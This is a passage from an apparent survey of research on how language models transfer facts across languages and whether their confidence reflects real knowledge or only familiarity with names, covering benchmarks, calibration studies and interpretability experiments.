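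Larger models hold many more local facts, and *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use such facts in other languages. The researchers looked for Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages. Of the twelve editions, for example, only the German one has an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German. The researchers wrote 384 questions from such articles and had them translated into the other languages. They assume that a missing article means there is little text on the subject in that language, which is reasonable on average but can't be checked for models with private training data.

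Gemini 2.0 Pro did best among the early-2025 models, answering 41.6% of the questions correctly in both the original language and translation. Of the questions it got right in the original language, it also got 65.0% right in translation. This rate ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts asked in Japanese to 100% for German facts asked in Indonesian. German and Indonesian use the same alphabet, though the languages are unrelated.

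Transfer also depended on direction. Facts learned in Hindi transferred to other languages at an average rate of 78.6%, while facts learned in other languages transferred to Hindi at 59.6%. Recalling a fact and stating it in Hindi seems harder than recalling one learned in Hindi and stating it in another language.

Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash progressively more help with the questions and showed that the models had often stored the relevant facts but couldn't always retrieve them.

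| Help given with the question | Right in both languages |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% |
| Name of the original language | 41.4% |
| Name of the language and title of the article | 47.4% |
| Opening of the article, in the original language | 94.3% |

The title contains the subject's name as the original language spells it. The title helped, which suggests that the model had tied some facts to that spelling and couldn't recall them from a translated one. Similarly, in the reversal curse, a model can hold a fact but fail to recall it from the wrong starting point. The title's effect favours the view that connections matter, because the number of documents stating the fact is the same whichever language the question is in.

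In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models got more facts right in the original language, but beyond 14 billion parameters the share of those facts that carried over to other languages rose only slightly.

The newest results on ECLeKTic come from Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, who tested twenty models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. They argue that accuracy in the second language is a misleading measure of transfer, because it rises whenever a model learns more facts in the first. Instead, they ask each question ten times in each language and fit a line:

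expected accuracy in the second language = *m* × accuracy in the original language

The slope *m* is the transfer score. With a slope of 0.8, a fact that the model gets right ten times out of ten in German would be right about eight times out of ten in Korean. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters answered 25.4% of translated questions correctly, and the 20-billion-parameter version answered 18.0%. Both had a slope of about 0.82, so the larger model had learned more facts but transferred about the same share of them between languages.

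The score, averaged over all twenty models, was 79.1 out of 100 between languages that share a script and 61.7 between languages that don't. Script made almost no difference on school mathematics or on multiple-choice questions that require reasoning. Newer models had also improved markedly on both of those tests, but Bajpai and colleagues describe progress on ECLeKTic as stalled. A method for solving an equation works in any language once a model has interpreted the question, but the model still has to retrieve a fact such as a dubbing actor's name.

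In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025), GPT-5 scored 45.8 on facts from high-resource languages when asked in other high-resource languages, and 45.3 when asked in lower-resource ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.8 and 43.7. These scores are well below Goldman and colleagues' figures for older models, so the two sets probably aren't comparable. Among the twelve languages in ECLeKTic, the script of the question's language seems to matter more than the amount of text in that language. All twelve are large languages, though, so the result may not hold for Zulu.

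### Is it better to ask in the local language?

If a fact exists mostly in Swedish text, a model should recall it more easily when asked in Swedish. But models are generally much better at English, which could outweigh that advantage. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compared asking in the local language with asking in English, in a study of 31 languages. Native speakers wrote 500 questions per language on locally relevant subjects, such as a singer unknown abroad, and translators put them into English.

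Accuracy was usually higher in the local language than in English, by 6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eleven models, and by 3 points for GPT-4o. The questions answered correctly also differed between the two languages. Of those that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in at least one language, it answered only 46% correctly in both.

Bengali, Urdu and Hindi were exceptions. Bengali ranked 26th of the 31 languages when the models answered in Bengali and 4th when they answered the same questions in English. The models apparently held many of the facts but had trouble understanding or writing Bengali. For Persian, Khmer and Malay, which were among the hardest languages, a low score alone can't show whether the models lacked the facts or the language skills.

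Overall accuracy was low. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 34.4%, with a 35-point gap between its best and worst languages. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the scoring accepted only exact matches with listed answers, so current models would probably score higher. Comparisons between languages are also rough. Tagalog came second overall, which Hupkes and Bogoychev attributed to easier questions.

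In many languages, GPT-4o scores differently on local questions than on translated English ones, by up to 22 points in one direction and 14 in the other. A good score on translated questions is therefore weak evidence of what a model knows about the place where people speak the language.

Accuracy differs by subject even within popular culture. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) tested small open models on music, films and sports, and most models did best on music and worst on sports. Differences in the amount of training text on each subject could explain that order.

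### Putting the missing text in the prompt

Bajpai and colleagues consider recall without a search engine less important in practice, since a model can look things up. Goldman and colleagues' 94.3% supports this view, and so does a more recent test with longer documents. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. The fact the models had to find was missing from the English article and more recent than their training data. Proprietary models found it about equally often with questions in either language. Three 8-billion-parameter open models did 12 to 18 points better when the question was in the language of the article that had the answer.

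Looking things up works less well when the model doesn't know the language itself. In the Kalamang experiments, models translated poorly when given a grammar book without its example sentences. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* includes sample translations into English that show what each part of the book contributed. With the example sentences alone, the model correctly produced "two" and "the red one", which it translated less accurately with the full book. This was also the only setting in which the model got most of "coconut leaves" right. The explanations were of some use, since a model given only those correctly translated "one hundred", which the model given only the examples missed.

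In one case, the model wrote "He/She" for a Kalamang pronoun that doesn't mark gender, as a grammar book would but an ordinary translation would not. The model had learned the conventions of writing about Kalamang along with the language. These examples are only a few sentences, and the researchers could not judge translations into Kalamang in the same way because none of them speaks it.

In ECLeKTic, Gemini already understood German and Korean and needed only one fact from the page. But a Kalamang sentence requires a dozen pieces of information, and the model has to find each in a book written in an unfamiliar notation.

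### Pages that teach the same mistake repeatedly

All of this assumes that text in a small language is correct, but for some languages much of it comes from machine translation. Volunteers on the Wikipedia editions of four African languages told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada closely related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

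Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of online text in a language with few speakers, so developers are likely to train on these pages. Machine errors are also more harmful than scattered human ones because they are consistent. If a translation program always picks the same wrong word for "harbour", that word appears in every article about a coastal town. The mistake is then frequent in the training data, in varied sentences and linked to many real places. Under both the frequency and the connectivity accounts, a model trained on those articles should learn the mistake well.

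The next translation program may then learn from these pages and produce more like them. Repetition could also make a model confident in the wrong word, since nothing in its training text contradicts it. The figures describe the pages but do not measure how much training on them harms any particular model.

Searching for an answer may not avoid the problem. In a second test, Ki and colleagues changed the English article so that it contradicted the other one. The models then strongly favored the article in the language of the question, so the same question got different answers in different languages. Further training reduced this preference by up to 61.5%. If the preference extends to smaller languages, a person asking in Inuktitut would tend to get the Inuktitut article's version even when the model also has a better English article.

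Bad text of this kind probably affects some subjects more than others. Editors can machine-translate only articles that already exist in another language, so the practice adds text about foreign cities and chemical elements but little about local people. It could make a model more accurate on world facts in a small language while damaging its vocabulary, and leave local history as thinly covered as before.

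### Persian by kind of text

Persian has far more text than Inuktitut or Kalamang, but researchers have separated the effects of different kinds of text most directly in Persian. The first row relies on evidence from other languages. The percentages in the other rows come from Oji and colleagues' small model and would be higher in a large one.

| Kind of text | Prediction for Persian | Evidence |
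|---|---|---|
| About the language | Sound explanations of grammar, mostly learned from English | Indirect: GPT-4o's accuracy on grammar questions varied widely between languages in Arčon and colleagues' test |
| In the language | Fluent sentences, and facts learned directly | Accuracy fell from 46.6% to 32.4% when Oji and colleagues deleted every Persian sentence naming the subject |
| About the wider world, in other languages | Partial knowledge of famous people and places, even if Persian text omits them | 41.5% of the globally famous facts that the model knew in English were also right in Persian |
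| On local matters, only in the language | Better answers in Persian than in English | 21.1% accuracy in English on Persian-related facts, about the same as guessing; Hupkes and Bogoychev found the same direction in most languages |

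## The view that a model's confidence reports what it knows

On this view, a model that makes up a Klingon word has some internal sign that it lacks the real one, so its confidence should be lower than for a word it has learned. This requires some part of the model's computation to depend on whether it can answer, and to influence its refusals, token probabilities or stated percentages. It does not require the model to be conscious of anything.

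### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, developed an early way to test this, using models with up to 52 billion parameters. A model answered a question, such as who was the third president of the United States. The researchers then put its answer into a new prompt, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability the model gave to (A), which they called P(True).

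Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% whatever the answer. With twenty examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped. For a question about the third US president, these might include Monroe, Adams and Jefferson. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

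Good calibration is easier on multiple-choice questions, because the model only has to compare the options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model might rank four wrong Klingon words sensibly and give no sign that all four are wrong.

### Predicting success before answering

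The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and counted the correct ones. They added a small output to the model and trained it to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. They called this prediction P(IK), where IK stands for "I know".

The table shows how well P(IK) worked for the largest model on other kinds of question. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25.

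| Questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on the first four kinds | Brier, trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

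After training on trivia, the model's confidence tended to be higher on arithmetic questions it got right than on those it got wrong, but its confidence levels didn't match its accuracy. On story completion, its confidence was low on nearly every question, and its Brier score was worse than if it had always answered 50%. A predictor that works on English trivia may therefore be badly calibrated on Klingon vocabulary, although that is an extrapolation.

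P(IK) responded to information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of being right. Its estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the researchers had not trained the predictor on prompts with articles. This suggests that P(IK) tracks whether the answer is available, but the article also shares many words with the question, and that overlap alone could have raised the estimate.

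A model could do well on these tests by estimating how hard a question is for anyone, without any access to what it has stored. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of text. On the 650 trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46.3% and B's was 40.9%. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, B's average was 47.7% and A's was 40.8%. Each model gave higher averages on the questions it could answer, but only by about six percentage points.

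They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted its own successes better than Model A predicted them (an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846), but the two were equally good at predicting Model A's. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, though P(IK) seems to measure mostly how difficult a question is in general. Later tests of whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider can (privileged access) address the same problem.

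The evidence was still mixed in 2026, when Liu and colleagues reviewed research on models' self-assessment. Some studies in their review found that models had no awareness of the limits of their knowledge, while others found some awareness, often less than people have. In another study they cover, leading models predicted their own success at tasks better than chance, but reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, predicted no better than other models. Kissling and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were overconfident. These studies all measure models by their outputs, and a model might have information about its own knowledge that its outputs reflect poorly.

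### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such information in the vectors a model uses to represent names. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about each one. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

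To break the vectors into parts, they used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that approximate each vector *x* as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a direction, each *a* is its weight and *b* is a constant. Training penalises nonzero weights, so only a few directions are active for any one vector, and these often correspond to something a person can recognise.

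Ferrando and colleagues gave each direction a score:

score = share of known entities for which it is active − share of unknown entities for which it is active

A direction active for 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones, for example, would score 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The researchers scored each direction separately on players, films, cities and songs, then picked the one with the highest minimum score, so that it had to work for all four. They found a direction for unknown names by reversing the subtraction.

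The best directions were in the middle layers of the model. One known-name direction was active for "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while an unknown-name direction was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. As expected, the unknown-name directions were active more often for these songs and the known-name directions less often.

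To test whether the directions influence behaviour, the researchers changed the vector for a name while the model was answering:

new *x* = *x* + α*d*

This is called steering, and α sets its strength. The researchers used the chat version of Gemma, which had been further trained to decline some questions. Adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also a question about a well-known basketball player. Refusals fell greatly when the researchers altered the model's weights so that they could no longer produce this direction. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly. In one example, it made the model invent an answer to a question it normally declined, about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

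These interventions were strong, with α set at about twice the length of the vector. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. Still, the directions came from the base model, which was trained only to predict text, and they controlled refusals in the chat version. The distinction between known and unknown names therefore seems to have existed before anyone trained the model to decline questions.

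The directions also affected recall. Some attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another, retrieve facts about a name. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names.

The model's statements about itself were less accurate. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, it tended to answer "yes" even for unknown ones. A model can therefore contain a usable signal about a name and still give a misleading answer about what it knows.

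### Refusal as the default, and how it misfires

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that declining to answer appears to be the default in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays, internal features that promote a "can't answer" response were already active, and the model declined. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball". The researchers then artificially activated the known-entity features in the question about Batkin, and the model made up an answer, such as chess.

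The method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, and the researchers had to push the features far beyond their normal activity to change the model's answers. Activating the features for unknown names was also not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The circuit is probably only part of how the model decides whether to answer.

This mechanism can also misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. The known-entity features may still switch off the refusal, and the model then gives a plausible answer. For example, when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Several known-entity features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer.

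This failure is likely with a famous invented language such as Klingon, though that is an inference, because neither study tested languages. The name "Klingon" appears in a lot of text about Star Trek, and the English word "spoon" is even more common, so a model asked for the Klingon word for "spoon" would be familiar with both terms but not with the translation. A signal tied to the name "Klingon" would also be about as strong for this request as for a question about Klingon word order, although the model may be able to answer only the word-order question. The same mechanism could make a model more confident in wrong answers about popular subjects generally.

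Researchers could test this inference on a model that can translate equally few words of Klingon and of Láadan, which has far less text. If the inference is right, the model should decline to translate into Láadan more often, because the name is less familiar. Jeong and colleagues found that ten open models got "A woman is reading" wrong in Klingon, but this doesn't settle the question, because they asked the models for translations and did not study refusals.

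*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes an explanation for why a model gives a plausible answer once nothing stops it from replying. The explanation relies on the kind of formula that Merullo and colleagues studied, which leads from any country to its capital. Such a formula produces an answer even for a subject the model has never encountered, which may make the gap in the model's knowledge harder to detect. Where no formula fits, a model may be more likely to decline to answer. The study tests this idea with questions about made-up entities in 15 relations.

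It is unclear what this implies for Klingon. No rule derives the Klingon word for "spoon" from the English one, which should make a model more likely to refuse to translate it. But a model can learn what Klingon words generally look like without learning many of them, and that may be enough for it to invent a convincing one.

### Why base models are calibrated over meanings

A model may give the same answer in many wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence:

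confidence = the largest, over all meanings *m*, of Σ P(answer | question) for answers that mean *m*

In one study, more than 650 evaluations tested models from half a billion to 72 billion parameters on trivia, difficult factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Base models that answered directly, even the smallest, were nearly always well calibrated.

Nobody trained the models to do this, so Nakkiran and colleagues looked for a reason in ordinary training, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that actually comes next. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could multiply the probability of every wording of the favourite by about 0.64 and rescale the total to 1, which would lower its confidence to 60%. Counting only whether the favourite is right, its average loss would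 change from

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

to

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673

A miscalibrated model could lower its loss with an easy adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

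The adjustment is easy only if the model can tell in advance how likely it is to end up at "Paris", since an answer that begins "It's" could still end in many different ways. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a model can estimate the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. To test this, the researchers added a small component to each of several base models and trained it to predict that spread on school mathematics problems. Models were better calibrated when the prediction was easier to learn.

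This is a limited form of self-knowledge. The model has to predict its own answer, but the theory doesn't require it to have any separate information about whether that answer is true.

Two changes often ruined this calibration. One was letting the models reason in writing before answering mathematics problems, since they could no longer predict their final answers beforehand. Base models then became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but a smaller share of the samples gave that answer.

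The further training that turns a base model into a chatbot often made models overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the model stayed fairly well calibrated after it was trained to imitate example answers, but not after it was then trained on preferences between answers. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar problem in their own chat models, but they largely fixed it by adjusting one setting to spread the probabilities more evenly. This suggests that much of the information in the probabilities had survived the training but their scale was wrong.

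Small base models appear less well calibrated when confidence is measured in other ways. Kissling and colleagues tested a single wording of each statement and found a calibration error of 0.299 for the smallest version of OPT, an older family of base models, and 0.154 for the largest. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided the effect of wording by grouping answers that had the same meaning.

Good calibration on difficult factual questions is encouraging, because it means a base model's answers disagree more when the model is less likely to be right. But the theory applies only to questions that resemble a reasonably large part of the training text. Correcting the model's confidence on Klingon vocabulary would reduce the total loss very little, so training may never have done it. The same could apply to any subject with little training text.

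### Where a stated percentage comes from

Most chatbot users can't see the model's token probabilities, so they have to rely on the confidence it states. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, whether a model works out its confidence when someone asks for it or has already formed an estimate by the time it finishes answering.

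In the prompts, a line break came after the model's answer and before the request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the line break cannot depend on the request. If changing that state alters the stated confidence, the model must have formed some of the relevant information before it processed the request.

Kumaran and colleagues found that pushing the state at the line break in a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction raised or lowered the rating. When they copied the state from a question the model had answered with low confidence into one it had answered with high confidence, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swapping states between two high-confidence questions did not have this effect. The changes worked in earlier layers at the line break than at the colon, as one would expect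 if information moves from the line break to the colon.

With a short prompt, they also blocked the model from using particular parts of the text when it produced its confidence rating. Blocking the question and answer changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more than blocking an unimportant token did. Blocking the line break changed it about 21% of the time. In a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also travelled through the text in between.

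The stored estimate contained information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the estimate as an assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

Despite the extra information, the stated ratings were no better than the average token probability at identifying correct answers (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). An assessment of fit could also depend partly on how familiar the answer looks, and the experiments do not separate fit from familiarity.

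Results on other kinds of self-report give further reason for caution, because a number that a model states about itself doesn't necessarily describe its state before someone asked. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate states such as how happy or focused they were, and compared the ratings with internal measurements of the same states. The ratings were only weakly related to measurements from before the question, and more strongly related to those from after it. Asking the question had changed the internal state, and an unrelated question about the length of the last reply changed it just as much. Confidence in an answer may work differently, and Kumaran and colleagues did find an influence on it from before the request.

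### Does the signal concern the entity or the fact?

The most careful version of this view is that models contain internal signals related to what they can answer, and that these signals affect what they do. It leaves open whether a signal concerns the particular fact or only the entity named in the question. *Do I Know This Entity?*, by Ferrando and colleagues, says that models "might" have self-knowledge, but its abstract on the conference website says that they can have it. The evidence better supports "might", because the researchers classed whole entities as known or unknown and did not look for a separate signal for each fact.

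*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) shows that a model's confidence can differ greatly from what it knows. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a simple probe could separate famous entities from fabricated ones almost perfectly, yet the models in the study still wrote fluent biographies of athletes who did not exist. The probe's signal was much worse at distinguishing fabricated entities from real but obscure ones, and the paper warns against using it to detect false statements about familiar entities.

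Some models make better use of the signal. In the same study, Google's Gemma 4 12B refused all five times when asked about 24 of 42 fabricated athletes and 28 of 42 obscure real ones, but only 7 of 42 famous ones. Such refusals would prevent many made-up answers about unknown people, but would do little for someone who asks for a rare word in a language whose name the model recognises.

There is weaker evidence of a signal that reflects more than whether the model recognizes a name. Ferrando and colleagues also compared questions that a chat version of Gemma answered correctly with questions it answered wrongly, and searched for directions whose strength just before the answer differed between the two groups. The direction that best separated them was also active in ordinary text about things nobody had disclosed or determined, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. It predicted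 errors with an AUROC of 0.73, which is well above chance but much less reliable than the separation between famous and fabricated names.

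## The view that confidence reports familiarity

People can often tell whether they know something before they recall it, and psychologists have long disagreed about how. In 1965 Joseph Hart proposed that the mind has a monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory, even when the person can't recall it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk without opening them, and argues that people have no such monitor. Instead, they try to recall the answer, then judge whether they know it by how much comes to mind and how easily, even if what comes to mind is wrong. Some researchers suspect that a language model's confidence has a similar basis.

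### Yale, *Swan Lake* and the feeling of knowing

In one of Koriat's experiments, people studied nonsense strings of letters and later recalled as many letters as they could. The more letters they produced, right or wrong, the surer they were that they would recognise the string. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (1995) extended this to general knowledge. People felt surer that they would recognise the correct answer when a question readily brought answers to mind, regardless of how well they actually recognised it.

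In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) combined this account with the psychologist Lynne Reder's idea that people start by judging how familiar the question itself looks. In Reder's work, people who had seen the sum 25 + 39 were later more likely to think they knew the answer to 25 × 39, a problem they had never seen.

Both effects seem to have influenced how Israelis answered when asked which US state Yale University is in. Nobody in one group knew, but 42% named a wrong state. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 45%, but only 8% did. Nobody in another group offered an answer for the College of William and Mary, and the group rightly felt that they didn't know.

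To separate the two effects, Koriat and Levy-Sadot asked 40 students many questions such as who composed the music for, or who choreographed, *Swan Lake* and the obscure ballet *The Legend of Joseph*. The students rated their chance of picking the right answer from four options. Their ratings averaged 49% for familiar names and 33% for unfamiliar ones, although a separate group had recalled the answers at similar rates (8% and 7%). Questions with many possible answers, such as those about composers, also got higher ratings, but mainly when the ballet was familiar. A familiar name apparently makes people search their memory, and whatever they find adds to their confidence.

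### Films, songs and basketball players

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked for a similar pattern in six models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They asked each model who directed each of 10,964 films, who performed each of 2,157 songs, and in which city each of 13,309 basketball players was born. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its answer.

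Confidence fell much less than accuracy as the questions got harder. GPT-3.5 answered correctly for 94% of films, with an average confidence of 99%, and for 35% of basketball players, with a confidence of 79%. The largest Qwen2.5 model answered correctly for only 8% of the players, with a confidence of 80%.

Ni and colleagues measured the popularity of a person or place by counting the Wikipedia pages in different languages that Wikidata links to it. About 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, depending on the subject, were more popular than the right ones. A name drawn at random from the right answers to other questions would be more popular about half the time, so these figures are less striking than they sound. The other models' figures for films and songs were also near half (44–64%). The wrong directors GPT-3.5 named were typically much less famous than the right ones.

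In basketball, by contrast, the wrong city was more popular than the right one in 69–79% of the other models' errors, and GPT-3.5's typical wrong city had more than twice as many Wikipedia pages as the right one. The models were least accurate on this subject and seem to have defaulted to big cities.

The more important result is the models' confidence in these errors. Ni and colleagues counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer. The table gives the correlation between this count and confidence among wrong answers only, with the popularity of each name held constant. The last column uses the player's own popularity instead of the count. The researchers left Qwen2.5 out of the basketball analysis because it got so few players right.

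| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball | Basketball: player's popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.46 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.22 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.22 | 0.25 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.23 | 0.24 | – | – |

Wrong answers are a good test of this view, because a model's confidence in them can't come from knowing the fact. For films and songs, the models were more confident in wrong answers that Wikipedia often mentions alongside the subject. Such an answer may still reflect something the model learned. If the model names a film's producer instead of its director, it has recalled a real connection to the film, but not the one the question asked for.

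The pattern has exceptions even for films. The four Qwen models' confidence depended slightly more on how famous the wrong director was than on how often the director and film appear together. GPT-3.5's confidence was slightly lower when the wrong director was more famous.

In basketball, confidence was not linked to joint mentions. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of such mentions, since the typical player and the right birthplace appear together in only a few articles. The fame of the player in the question raised confidence instead, but only weakly. This looks like Reder's effect, whereas the results for films and songs look more like Koriat's. The basketball result is also the closest match to a request for the Klingon word for "spoon".

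These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would answer more of the questions correctly. Within the Qwen2.5 family, though, the link between joint mentions and confidence was no weaker in larger models. The counts come from Wikipedia because the models' training text is private, and Wikipedia counts can match that text poorly. The mismatch probably weakens the correlations more than it creates them. The results are still correlations, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody varied how often these models saw a name.

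### What popularity data adds

Ni and colleagues then tried to correct the models' confidence. They trained a small network on half of the answers to predict whether an answer was right, using the confidence and popularity figures, and tested it on the other half. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and the calibration error (ECE) from 0.356 to 0.050.

Popularity had little to do with the second improvement. A network that received only the model's confidence did almost as well.

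| Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, unchanged | 0.356 | 0.839 |
| Corrected using confidence alone | 0.052 | 0.840 |
| Corrected using confidence and joint mentions | 0.050 | 0.877 |

The models had been overconfident in a regular way, and rescaling their probabilities fixed most of that. What the counts added was discrimination.

This gain is weaker support for the familiarity view than it may appear. In the five open models, the typical wrong answer about a film or song appeared with the subject in at most one Wikipedia article, while right answers typically did so in eleven or more. Counting joint mentions is therefore partly a way of checking whether the answer is right. Confidence rises with joint mentions but seems to reflect them poorly, since adding the counts would not have improved discrimination if confidence had already fully reflected them.

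### When every wrong option is famous

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much starker result. The study gave 22 open models multiple-choice questions and sorted the answers by the popularity of the chosen option, measured by Wikipedia page views. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular.

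Most of that fall comes from how the researchers chose the wrong options. They wrote several versions of each question, and their detailed breakdown uses 874 questions in the "Popular Trap" version, in which every wrong option is more popular than the right one. The breakdown's figures differ slightly from the headline ones.

| Popularity of the chosen option | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
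| Low | 0.526 | 0.464 |
| Medium | 0.572 | 0.565 |
| High | 0.524 | 0.035 |

Accuracy doesn't decline steadily here. It rises and then collapses, and a model that picked options at random would show much the same collapse. It would choose the right answer a quarter of the time, but only 4.2% of the right answers to these questions are highly popular. It would choose the most popular option, which is always wrong, another quarter of the time. The share of its highly popular choices that were right would then be at most about

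(0.25 × 0.042) ÷ (0.25 × 0.042 + 0.25) ≈ 4%

In the same study, 99.8% of errors on questions the models could answer without options went to an option more popular than the correct one. The design also guarantees this figure, because no other kind of error was available.

The models were about as confident in highly popular choices, which were nearly always wrong, as in unpopular ones, which were right almost half the time. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to which answers were right. It also didn't rise with popularity, which it should have done if a famous name by itself makes a model confident.

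A fairer test of whether models tend to pick famous names is to compare versions of the same question with different wrong options. Across all 22 models and four sets of questions, the popularity of the wrong options had almost no effect on average accuracy, which was 42.5% when they were chosen at random, 43.8% when they were all more popular than the right answer, and 43.3% when they were mostly less popular. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous wrong options can be easier to rule out because they fit the question less well, which may hide some of the tendency to pick famous names.

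Newer and larger models lost accuracy. On the 874 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% with random wrong options to 58.7% in the trap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 62.8% to 55.4%.

In another version, the right choice was "none of the above", and the named options were one very popular answer and two unpopular ones. The open models chose "none of the above" only 11% of the time, the popular name 34%, and each unpopular name 27.5% on average. The low rate for "none of the above" fits what Kadavath and colleagues had found with much older models. Since all the names were wrong, knowing the right answer can't explain the preference for the popular one. The models seem to favor popular names, but far less than a fall from 0.45 to 0.03 suggests.

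### Does confidence follow the name or the fact?

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared fame with knowledge directly, using more recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 200 questions were about either very popular or very obscure subjects. Each model read a document containing a false answer, reasoned about it, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

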